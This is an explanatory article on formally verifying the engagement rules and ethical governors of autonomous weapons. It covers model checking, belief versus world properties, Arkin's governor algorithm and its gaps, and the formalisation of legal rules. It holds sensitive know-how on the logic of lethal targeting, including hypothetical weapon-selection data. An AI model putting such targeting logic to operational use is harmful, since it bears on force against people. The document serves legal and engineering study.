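# Model checking the engagement rules and ethical governors of autonomous weapons

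## The decision layer of an autonomous weapon and what model checking does

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and several states use a similar one. It covers some old and simple devices, including mines, and the close-in defences that shoot down incoming missiles. Such weapons may use artificial intelligence but need not. The ICRC reports that militaries today typically use them only against targets like missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and almost always with an operator who watches and can step in.

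The ICRC also sees those limits loosening. For weapons that have to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, some researchers propose dividing the software in two. A learned component labels what the sensors detect, and a separate component, the decision layer, applies explicit rules to determine whether the weapon may fire. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can check them by machine, usually with model checking, which automatically searches every state a model can reach to see whether a stated property always holds. A successful check is a mathematical proof about the rules. It is harder to say what the check proves about the weapon, because the proof takes the learned component's labels as given.

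### One decision, from sensor to trigger

Suppose a drone on patrol films a truck. The camera delivers the image as a grid of numbers. The classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples, turns the image into a label with a confidence score from 0 to 1, such as "hostile vehicle, 0.93". Engineers can treat the score as a probability only after checking the network's scores against how often its labels are right.

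Next, a short piece of ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, the truck passes, and the code records a logical fact: vehicle 7 is hostile. The decision layer then applies the rule to this fact and others, for instance that vehicle 7 is inside the mission area, that no sensor reports civilians nearby and that the operator's authorisation is still in force. If the rule requires all four facts, the layer permits firing when all four are present and refuses otherwise. The synthetic test case in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) sets similar conditions, allowing the weapon to act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets and has high confidence in its classification.

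The threshold discards the exact confidence score, so a truck at 0.91 and a truck at 0.99 give the rule the same fact. Some designs keep the score. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes an unarmed drone that assesses landing sites with the same two layers as the weapon. A neural network segments the image, the resulting facts can carry probabilities, and a logic program calculates hazard and safety scores from them. A language model drafted candidate rules for that program and experts kept control of the final version, but no neural network runs inside the decision layer during flight.

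### Why engineers keep the rules apart

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends rules for high-level decisions, mainly because people can inspect them. Logical statements are explicit, so a person can see why the system chose as it did. A neural network is much harder to inspect. The paper recommends neural networks for jobs such as labelling images, with no direct connection between the learned component and anything that moves. In a weapon, this would include anything that fires.

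Explicit rules also have practical advantages. A military lawyer can read a rule and object to it, and a commander can shrink the permitted area for a mission without retraining anything. A finite set of rules over a finite set of facts has a finite number of combinations, so a computer can go through all of them. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule like "hold fire near a school". Formal methods for neural networks exist, but they check narrower properties. Luckcuck gives the example of whether two images that look identical to a person could receive different labels.

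Someone has to write the rules, and some problems are hard to express in logic at all. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, adds that designers must choose in advance which rules to include, so a rule-based system handles unanticipated situations badly. Model checking does not solve this problem, because it checks every combination of the facts that the designers included but none that involves a fact they left out.

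### What the rules have to express

The engagement rules are the conditions for using force. They draw on the law of war and on the orders for a particular mission. Most of the legal conditions come from three principles.

The principle of distinction, in the ICRC's summary, separates civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. An attacker may aim only at the latter group. Civilians are protected from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting, so a person's status can change within minutes.

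Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. An ethical governor is a separate component that examines each proposed lethal action and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Nallur concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

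Precautions are duties of care before and during an attack. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Rules of engagement are a commander's or government's orders about when, where and how its troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for political or tactical reasons, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules for guarding a checkpoint, six of critical priority and four of high priority. They are meant to constrain a language model, but they show what such orders look like. One rule forbids pursuit beyond the checkpoint perimeter without authorisation, a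 restriction that comes from the mission and not from the law of war. Another reads, "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring."

The perimeter rule is easy to put into logic because a position is either inside a boundary or outside it. The first rule on the list, which bars lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, is harder. A programmer can write "hostile intent confirmed" as a single yes-or-no fact, which makes the rule look as precise as the perimeter rule, but the hard part is deciding from the sensor evidence whether to set that fact to yes.

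Lawyers also disagree about whether a machine may do this work, and a proof about the rules does not settle the disagreement. In the ICRC's view, the three principles presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and people cannot delegate the legal determination to a machine process. Some military lawyers instead read the duty of precaution as requiring an analysis, which software might one day do as well as a person.

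### Model checking from scratch

In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently developed model checking, which they describe in *Model Checking* (2009). The method needs a model of the system, a property to check and a search procedure.

The model consists of states and transitions. A state is a complete snapshot of everything the model tracks, and a transition is a step from one state to the next. Take a toy weapon controller with three phases, watching, ready and firing, and one outside fact: the operator's authorisation, which is on or off. Three phases times two values makes six possible states. At each step the authorisation may change or stay as it is, and then the controller moves:

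- From watching, it goes to ready if the authorisation is on, and otherwise stays where it is.
- From ready, it goes to firing.
- From firing, it goes back to watching.

The property is a sentence in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its two basic operators are G, "always", and F, "eventually". Along a sequence of states, G p is true if p holds in every state, and F p is true if p holds in at least one. The property that matters for the toy controller is

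G (firing → authorised)

or, in English: always, if the weapon is firing, the authorisation is on. This is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires something good to happen at some point, for example G (request → F answer): every request for authorisation eventually gets an answer. Both kinds are necessary. A weapon that never fires satisfies every safety property about firing, and nobody would buy it.

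The search begins at the starting state, watching with the authorisation off, and follows every transition, then every transition from the states it has just found, until nothing new turns up. In the toy it reaches five of the six states. One of them is firing with the authorisation off, so the property fails. The model checker then returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure:

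1. Watching, authorisation off.
2. Ready, authorisation on.
3. Firing, authorisation off.

The operator withdrew permission one step before the shot, and the controller did not check the authorisation again. The repaired controller tests it a second time in the ready phase and goes back to watching if it is off. A search of the repaired model reaches four states, none of them a violation, so the property now holds. Clarke and colleagues consider counterexamples invaluable for debugging, and report that some people use model checking just to get them.

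A model M has a set of states S, a relation R that gives the transitions between states, and a labelling L that lists the basic facts true in each state. Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula f is true in M at a starting state s, written M, s ⊨ f.

### How this differs from testing

A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and looks at the results. Someone testing the toy controller would probably switch the authorisation on and check that the controller fires, then switch it off and check that the controller holds. Both tests pass. The fault appears only if the tester withdraws authorisation in one particular step. A real controller may have thousands of such steps, and model checking can check them without a tester having to think of each one.

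Model checking is limited by the number of states a system can have. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 1,048,576 combinations, and Clarke and colleagues put the limit of the simplest kind of checker, which stores each state one by one, at about a million states. Ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion combined states. This growth is known as state explosion. Checkers can handle much larger systems by storing sets of states compactly or by using models that leave out detail, but Clarke and colleagues still expected state explosion to remain the field's main challenge.

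Unlike model checking, testing has the advantage of running the real system. A test flight can expose a loose connector or a camera that fogs up in the cold, faults that a model contains only if someone included them.

### Checking a model and checking the program

A proof about a model carries over to the weapon only if the model is faithful. In his part of the lecture, Sifakis defines faithfulness as a relation between model and system that can be checked. If a simplified model allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, then an "always" property that holds in the model also holds in the system. The extra behaviour can only cause false alarms, which are counterexamples that could never occur in practice. If the model leaves out something the real system can do, the proof may not apply to the system. Sifakis wrote in 2009 that exact models were fairly easy to obtain for computer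 hardware and harder for software, and that nobody knew how to build them at the same level of detail for hardware and software together.

Checking the program itself avoids the mistakes engineers can make when writing a separate model of it. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) do this with AJPF, a tool that works through all possible executions of a decision-making program and compares each one with the required property. The checker still needs some description of the inputs, and the proof holds only if the underlying machine runs the program correctly.

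*GRAVITAS* (2019) describes an underwater vehicle whose planner generates high-level plans directly from the model that the checker has verified. One of the verified properties is that no plan brings the vehicle to the surface within three units of distance of a hostile vessel. This verification covers only the plan, and the vehicle still depends on its sensors to locate the hostile vessel.

### What the program believes and what is true

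AJPF checks BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires (their goals) and intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing). A belief here is an entry in a list of facts. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes how this works for a robot in a nuclear waste store. Software processes the raw sensor data, the agent turns the result into beliefs, and the beliefs determine which of its prepared plans it follows. A weapon might have a plan to request permission to fire if its goal is to protect the convoy and its beliefs include that vehicle 7 is hostile and that the authorisation is on.

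Beliefs can be false. So there are two quite different things to prove. A belief property is a statement about what the system does given what it believes:

G ¬(believes civilian(x) ∧ fires at x)

It never fires at what it believes is civilian. A world property is a statement about what happens in fact:

G ¬(civilian(x) ∧ fires at x)

The model checker AJPF can establish that the agent controlling a weapon never fires at a target it believes is a civilian, without any information about how good the classifier is. The formula for never firing at a civilian differs only in leaving out the belief operator, but the first property doesn't guarantee it, because the classifier may misidentify a civilian.

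Fisher and colleagues' method feeds the agent every possible combination of incoming reports, true or false, and checks its choices each time. In one example, a rescue robot searches an area after an earthquake. They verify that if the robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This property holds even if the sensors miss a survivor under the rubble. To prove the stronger result that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty, they have to assume that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work. An assumption about the accuracy of the inputs is called the perception assumption, and no world property follows from a belief property without one.

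They defend their focus on beliefs by arguing that nobody can model the real world exactly, and that we judge people similarly, by whether they made a competent choice with the information they had. They also think it crucial to distinguish a machine that knowingly picks a dangerous option from one that does so by mistake. This defense is persuasive for a rescue robot but less so for a weapon, because the duty of precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. The law therefore also regulates the quality of the beliefs, which a belief property does not check.

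Engineers usually record that quality in a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each true class. The numbers below are invented, for a test on 1,000 images:

| True class | Labelled hostile | Labelled civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicle (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicle (800) | 16 | 784 |

The classifier is right 964 times out of 1,000. Suppose a decision layer that relies on it has been proved never to permit fire at a vehicle the layer believes is civilian. The layer believes the 16 civilian vehicles in the bottom row are hostile, so if the other conditions hold, it permits fire at all 16 without violating the proved property.

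### How much of this exists

Almost all of this work is research. Two searches of the preprint literature found no fielded weapon with formally verified engagement logic. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not cover news reports, manufacturers' websites or government documents, and a military could well keep such work secret. Still, a reviewer has no obvious public precedent to copy.

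The published work is still far from battlefield use. Fisher and colleagues checked an agent for an unmanned aircraft against three of the British Rules of the Air, in a simulated environment. Those three rules are a small part of the full document, which *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) puts at about 15,000 words and describes as impractical to formalise in full, partly because some passages are ambiguous. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement as executable clauses reviewed by a legal officer, but it illustrates the idea with a fictional search-and-rescue exercise and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. The work closest to an actual weapon is older and starts from the ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin presented in 2008.

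## The ethical governor: a component that can veto a shot

The designer of a decision layer must choose where in the weapon's software to apply the rules. They can guide the choice of action from the start, or they can block an action that breaks them after the rest of the software has chosen it. Arkin took the second approach. In 2009 he built a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and researchers still use it as a reference point. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a proposal for monitoring how intelligent machines behave over time, names it among its closest forerunners.

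Arkin took the word "governor" from James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept an engine's speed within safe bounds. He wanted a component that would keep a robot's use of force legal.

### Between the controller and the weapon

A robot's controller turns sensor reports into a proposed action. Normally the proposal goes straight to the actuators, the parts that move or fire. Arkin's governor sits between the controller and the actuators and checks every proposed lethal action.

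Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor's task with sets. Let ρ be the response the controller proposes, and let E be the set of permissible lethal responses. If ρ is lethal and belongs to E, the governor allows it. If ρ is lethal but not in E, the governor replaces it with ∅, the null response, or a permissible alternative. The governor must also notify the robot's planning software, so it can replan, and warn the operator which rule was involved.

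The governor's position between the controller and the weapon makes verification much easier, because nobody has to know how the controller reached its proposal. A model of the governor can let the controller propose anything at any time, so a proof about the governor holds even if the controller is a neural network that no one can analyse. But the proof depends on every lethal command passing through the governor. It does not cover shots that take another path from the controller to the weapon, such as one an engineer might add for maintenance.

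### How the governor stores its rules

Each rule is a record with a fixed set of fields. This is the record for cultural property, with the legal text shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including religious buildings |
| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

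Another field, the classification, sorts rules by legal principle so that the software can apply them in order. The program evaluates the logical form, and an operator can read the descriptions to learn why the governor blocked a shot.

A rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the law of war or from the rules of engagement. A prohibition applies whenever its logical form is true. Obligations are orders to use force, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and come only from the rules of engagement.

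The prototype stores the law of war in long-term memory, which stays the same from mission to mission and can be changed only with two people's permission. It stores the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory. Every record also has an "active" field, which the design allows operators to use for overrides. The governor ignores inactive records, so switching off a prohibition has the same effect as deleting it. A reviewer should check who can change that field on a law-of-war record, as well as who can edit the record itself.

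### From sensor data to facts

For each possible target, the perception system must supply a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is the system's certainty that the target belongs to that class. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each class. A target counts as sufficiently discriminated when λ reaches τ. The robot may not engage a target below the threshold, though it could move to get a better view. The truck example uses the same threshold step, but here the threshold can change with the mission. Arkin and colleagues assume that accurate discrimination will become possible, but say that in most situations it is beyond the state of the art.

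A program called the evidence generator combines the perception data with maps, mission limits and outside intelligence. From these it produces logical assertions, such as that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission allows attacks) or near a medical facility. It writes the assertions on the evidence blackboard, a shared list that it rebuilds every time the controller proposes an action.

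The constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp, compares the blackboard with the active rules. If the rules forbid the shot, it sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gate in front of the actuators. If the shot passes every check, the permitter receives a message that lethal force is permissible. An engineer has to make the permitter block the shot when it receives no message, because a crashed interpreter would send no suppression message and the shot might otherwise go through.

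### The decision algorithm, line by line

The prototype's decision algorithm works as follows:

1. Continue only while the robot has authorisation for lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.
2. Check whether the target is sufficiently discriminated. If it isn't, do not fire.
3. Check the prohibitions. All of them must be false.
4. If any prohibition is true, do not fire. If a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded, notify friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise report and replan.
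5. If no prohibition is true, check the obligations. At least one must be true. If none is, do not fire, and continue the mission.
6. If an obligation is true, search for a proportionate way to attack, then engage.

The obligation in step 5 makes the governor stricter than the law. The governor blocks even a lawful attack if no commander has ordered attacks on that kind of target.

Steps 3 and 5 handle an empty list differently. If a loading error leaves no obligations in the governor's memory, none can be true, so the weapon safely does not fire. If the error loses the prohibitions instead, none of those can be true either, but the shot passes the check, which is dangerous because a missing prohibition might have forbidden it.

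Missing facts have a similar effect. If the map does not show a cemetery, the evidence generator produces no evidence of it. An interpreter that treats a missing fact as false, as logic programs commonly do, will then not apply the cultural prohibition. But a missing fact about the target's identity stops the shot at step 2.

The surrender branch also depends on the list of prohibitions, because the algorithm reaches it only after finding that some prohibition is true. The branch therefore protects a target who surrenders in an open field only if someone has written a prohibition that mentions surrender.

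### Choosing a weapon and a release point

The collateral damage estimator carries out the search in step 6. It starts with the most effective weapon for the target and considers every release point from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It rejects points where the attack would break a prohibition. For each remaining point, it estimates the structural damage and casualties, which the designers call "carnage", and it keeps the point with the least. If that point's carnage is too high for the target's military necessity, or if every point breaks a prohibition, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

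A table defines how much is too much:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

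The designers call these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as a policy. Whatever the values, people decide how necessary the target is and what each row allows, and the governor looks up the answer. It applies a judgement that somebody made in advance, so Nallur's conclusion that no known governor can work out proportionality still stands. The bottom row, level 5, permits any amount of civilian harm as long as the attack breaks no prohibition, whereas the legal test requires weighing harm against advantage in every case.

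The order of the search is also a problem. The search starts with the most effective weapon and accepts the first one that meets the limit, so it never checks whether a less effective weapon would hurt fewer people. In the invented data for a small convoy, a 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance of neutralising the convoy and a radius of 2,000 feet for civilian casualties, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the bomb's best release point causes "low" damage and the target is at level 2, the search stops before it reaches the missile. This is hard to reconcile with the duty of precaution. A lawyer could reply that a missile which fails four times out of five is no real alternative, but the algorithm doesn't compare the two weapons at all.

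### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two bombs followed a fixed route over two kill zones. It was allowed to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that any restraint had to come from the governor.

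In one scenario, which Arkin and colleagues say they based loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers have gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The controller proposes to attack. The blackboard records that the target is a group of soldiers, that the system has discriminated it, that it is inside a kill zone and that it is close to a cultural landmark, which is how the cemetery is classed. Being close to a landmark triggers the cultural prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the rule responsible.

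In the other scenario, a convoy is in the second kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the whole attack, and the order to engage convoys makes it obligatory. The search then rejects a release point where the bomb would damage the hospital. It selects one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

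The description of this mission is inconsistent about the targets' military necessity. It sets the necessity at level 2, which it describes as relatively low, but its explanation of the convoy attack describes the necessity as moderate. If "moderate" means level 3, the table allows medium damage as well as low. The attack is allowed either way, because the estimated casualties were low. But anyone building a formal model has to choose a level, and in a different scenario that choice could determine whether the weapon fires.

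The scenarios show that the program can follow its rules in two cases that its designers chose. These tests did not formally verify the algorithm, and they used no camera or classifier, so the facts on the blackboard came from a simulated world. It is unclear whether the US military ever wanted the system. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier defence grants, and that he got little or no feedback on such projects.

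### What a verifier would want to prove

Several properties follow from the algorithm. The most obvious one covers steps 2, 3 and 5:

G (engage → discriminated ∧ ¬prohibited ∧ obligated)

The nested checks guarantee that the weapon engages only when the target is sufficiently discriminated, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, as long as the facts don't change between the check and the shot.

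The conditions in step 1 should also hold at the moment of firing:

G (engage → authorised ∧ necessary ∧ responsible)

A model checker would probably find a counterexample here, because the algorithm has the same fault as the toy controller. A loop of this kind tests its conditions at the start of each pass, then searches for a weapon and release point. If the operator withdraws authorisation during the search, the algorithm does not check again before the shot.

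The weapon must also not fire if the search fails:

G (no proportionate option → ¬engage)

The algorithm printed in 2009 does not satisfy this, because it goes from the search directly to "Engage target" with no branch for a failed search. According to the accompanying text, the governor blocks the attack in that case. The 2012 version by Arkin and colleagues adds the missing condition. A reader may overlook the gap because the text makes the intention clear, but a programmer who implemented only the listing would build a weapon that fires even when the search fails.

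Finally, the gate should open only on an explicit message:

G (engage → permission received for this proposal)

This excludes both the crashed interpreter and a permission left over from an earlier proposal. A verifier should also check that the weapon fires in at least one run of the model.

These are all belief properties. "Discriminated" means that λ reached τ, and "prohibited" means that a rule matched the facts on the blackboard.

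*Mechanical Conscience* criticises ethical governors for judging individual actions or short plans and missing how behaviour develops over time. Arkin and colleagues had already partly addressed this in 2012 with a second component, the ethical adaptor. After each attack, it compares the actual damage with the estimate and, if the damage was much worse, raises a number called "guilt". Only an operator can lower this number during a mission. As it rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first, and at the maximum it disables all weapons until people have reviewed the mission. For a model of one mission without operator overrides, this gives a property about the whole sequence of events: G (maximum reached → G ¬engage). How much protection this would give depends on the settings. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily for the demonstration, and the formula adds less guilt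 when the mission is more important.

### Putting the rules somewhere else

*Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) compares governors that filter the options before a system decides with separate governors that veto the decision. Filtering takes more computation, because the system has to assess every option. A separate governor only has to approve or reject the decision, but someone could remove or hack it while the rest of the system keeps working. This is a serious weakness in a weapon, because a drone without its governor would still fly and shoot.

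Another approach builds the rules into the agent's own choice of plans. In a survey for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin cites work by Louise Dennis and colleagues on BDI agents that pick the most ethical plan available. Their examples come from civilian aviation, such as an unmanned aircraft that runs low on fuel or meets another aircraft flying erratically. A veto is not much use there, because an aircraft running out of fuel has to do something, and if every plan breaks some rule, it needs a way to find the least bad one. A weapon nearly always has an acceptable default, which is not to fire, so a veto suits the decision to fire better than it suits the rest of the machine's behaviour.

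When the rules are placed inside the agent, the proof must cover the agent's beliefs, goals and plans, because the rules no longer work independently of them. This takes more effort, but it can show why the agent chose a plan, whereas a governor receives only the final proposal.

A consequence engine also simulates what each action would lead to. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes one that Alan Winfield and colleagues built in Bristol. It simulates nearby people and other robots as well, using simple assumptions about where they are going, and scores each option by measures such as how close a human would come to danger. One version tried every action on a grid of possible positions, and a later one tried a sample.

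*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a small example in which two humanoid robots play a game with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stands in for a human. The other guesses which button the "human" is heading for from its direction of movement. About once a second it simulates five options, such as doing nothing or pointing to a button, and carries out the best one if the scores differ enough. The simulation assumes that the human always follows the robot's pointing. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) recounts an earlier experiment by Winfield's group in which two stand-ins for humans headed for a hole at the same time. The robot had no rule for whom to save first and sometimes dithered between them.

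Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, reimplemented a consequence engine so that AJPF could check it, but such a check takes the engine's predictions as given. The perception assumption must therefore expand to require that the system is right about both what is there now and what will happen next. Arkin's governor has the same problem because its damage estimator is a small consequence engine. It predicts casualties from blast radii and the system's information about the surroundings. If a bus pulls up beside the taxi after the estimate, the attack that takes place will differ from the one approved using the table.

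More recent designs combine these approaches. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) pairs a continuous estimate of risk with a logical check of the rules, for robot arms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses social, legal and ethical rules to steer a system while it runs, and presents the ease of changing those rules as an advantage. In a weapon, that would also be a risk, because every change to the rules requires a new proof. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that, for certain kinds of attack, several officers each control a separate interlock and all of them must allow the use of force, so that a single compromised component cannot authorise a shot.

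### Is such a governor ethical?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejected the whole idea of an ethical governor in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). He considered the comparison with Watt's governor misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, but an army may not want an ethical governor to work. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he explained that impartial rules will sometimes favour the enemy. He also asked who had ever checked the secret code, and wanted independent parties to build such modules.

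Model checking helps with part of this, because an outside reviewer can rerun the check without trusting the people who built the weapon. But the reviewer needs the code and the rules, and an army can keep these and the proof secret.

Matthias also argues, in Sharkey's summary, that the governor is only an adviser, because the military can adjust or override it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that if the governor blocks a shot and the operator insists, the system explains why it blocked the shot, two people have to sign, and a message goes to military lawyers for later review. These safeguards are sensible, but Matthias is right to call the governor an adviser. The override also weakens the claim that can be proved. Instead of "the weapon never fires when a prohibition applies", it becomes "the weapon never fires when a prohibition applies unless two people have signed". A reviewer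 who sees only the first version has been misled.

His deeper objection is that morality requires the ability to dissent. A soldier can refuse an immoral order, while the governor can only follow its program. It does refuse orders that break its rules, but it cannot object to a cruel order that the rules allow. Arkin himself says in the UNODA survey that such systems are unlikely to be moral agents anytime soon. He claims that they could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because a robot does not have to protect itself, can wait when it is unsure, and feels no fear or anger. He also thinks that designers could spare robots the human habit of forcing new information into an expected pattern, which he believes contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. The governor would contribute little to these advantages, which depend mostly on better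 sensors and better target identification.

Sharkey suggests that the governor is closer to a cash machine programmed to pay out the right amount. That seems fair, but the governor can still be useful. A reviewer can ignore the word "ethical" and ask which rules the governor enforces. Vanderelst and Winfield warn more generally that the abilities an ethical robot needs can easily serve harmful ends, so preventing misuse takes law as well as engineering.

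For a verifier, the most important objection is that the rules themselves can contradict each other. Matthias points to the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin used as an example. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory, which on Matthias's reading would include civilian airliners. Arkin's algorithm can handle this conflict because a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so the system holds its fire if it has identified the aircraft as civilian. Software can also search for such contradictions before a mission if someone has written the rules in logic.

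A different Kosovo rule, which Sharkey quotes from Matthias's discussion, is much harder. It allows minimum force against a person who is "about to commit an act which endangers life" if there is no other way to prevent it. Giving one rule priority over another does not help, because the difficulty, as with the checkpoint rule about hostile intent, is deciding which evidence is enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, describes translating a constraint into signals that a machine can use as the chief unsolved technical problem.

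## Writing engagement rules so that a machine can check them

Before a model checker can test an engagement rule, somebody has to translate it from a sentence into a formula. The sentence usually leaves questions open, such as how close to a hospital is too close, and whoever writes the formula has to answer them. Civil aviation shows that people may formalise only a small part of a rulebook, even when it contains nothing as contentious as proportionality.

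The researchers who checked an unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air formalised three passages, which *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* quotes. Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right if there is danger of collision. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, and it may not taxi there without permission. The three passages contain about 55 of the Rules' 15,000 words. Another team could formalise more, but even these passages require decisions about what counts as "near" and as "danger".

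Traffic law raises the same problem. A German rule says that a driver who changes lanes to overtake must not endanger anyone following. To formalise the rule, Rizaldi and colleagues first had to define "endanger" precisely, a step they called concretisation. Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, replaced the duty of "reasonable care" with five rules and a formula for the minimum safe distance. Critics replied that the rules keep the car from being to blame for an accident, which is different from avoiding accidents. A formula for "feasible precautions" could likewise protect a weapon's operator from blame without protecting many civilians.

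### Choosing a logic

Propositional logic combines facts with "and", "or" and "not". Arkin's governor uses it for the cultural property rule, which applies if the target is discriminated and close to a landmark. Such formulas are easy to read, but they describe a single moment, so they cannot express that an authorisation must still be in force when the weapon fires.

Temporal logic can describe how a system behaves over time, and it comes in several versions. The simplest describes one run of the system at a time, so it cannot express that an operator always has a way to bring the weapon back to a safe state. To express this, engineers use a version that adds A, "on every path", and E, "on at least one path". The property is then written AG EF safe, which means that from every state the weapon can reach, some path leads to a safe one. Other versions add clock time, so a formula can require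 the weapon to be safe within two seconds of an abort.

Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. This is closer to how lawyers write, because it separates what an agent ought to do from what it does. A model checker, however, usually takes temporal formulas, so engineers have to translate:

| Rule | Example | Temporal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Do not fire outside the zone | G (fire → in_zone) |
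| Obligation | Acknowledge every abort | G (abort → F acknowledged) |
| Permission | The weapon may fire | EF fire |

The translation of permission is the weakest, because EF fire means only that at least one run of the model contains a shot. A commander who says "you may fire" means more than that.

*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) combines the two logics for an unmanned aircraft preparing to take off. The aircraft's actions are labelled obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and an algorithm removes the forbidden ones from the model. A model checker then checks, for example, whether any path still leads to take-off. With between 3 and 40 obstacles, each check took roughly 41 to 116 milliseconds. Because the forbidden actions are removed first, the check shows only whether the rules leave the aircraft a way to take off, not whether the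 aircraft would break them. To find out whether a weapon obeys its rules, a verifier has to leave the forbidden actions in the model and check whether the controller takes them.

### Exceptions and priorities

Most engagement rules have exceptions, and the word "unless" can be hard to translate into logic. "Do not fire unless authorised" translates directly to G (fire → authorised). "Engage the convoy unless a hospital is near" is harder, because logic textbooks often read "p unless q" as "p or q, or both". On this reading, a nearby hospital cancels the order to engage but does not forbid engaging, so a weapon that attacks the convoy anyway still satisfies the order. A commander who wants to forbid the attack needs a second formula, G (hospital_near → ¬engage).

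*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out another problem with the "or" reading, using a care robot. The robot should open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Treating "unless" as "or" makes the meaning depend on whether the writer puts both exceptions into one formula or splits them into two. The paper therefore attaches an action to each exception. Let c₀ be the request, c₁ undressed and c₂ highly distressed, with a₀, a₁ and a₂ the matching actions. Written out with the last exception taking priority, the rule becomes:

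- c₀ ∧ ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ → a₀
- c₀ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ → a₁
- c₀ ∧ c₂ → a₂

No two of these conditions can be true at once, so the formulas now encode the order of priority. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives such rules a precise logical form that ordinary solvers can process.

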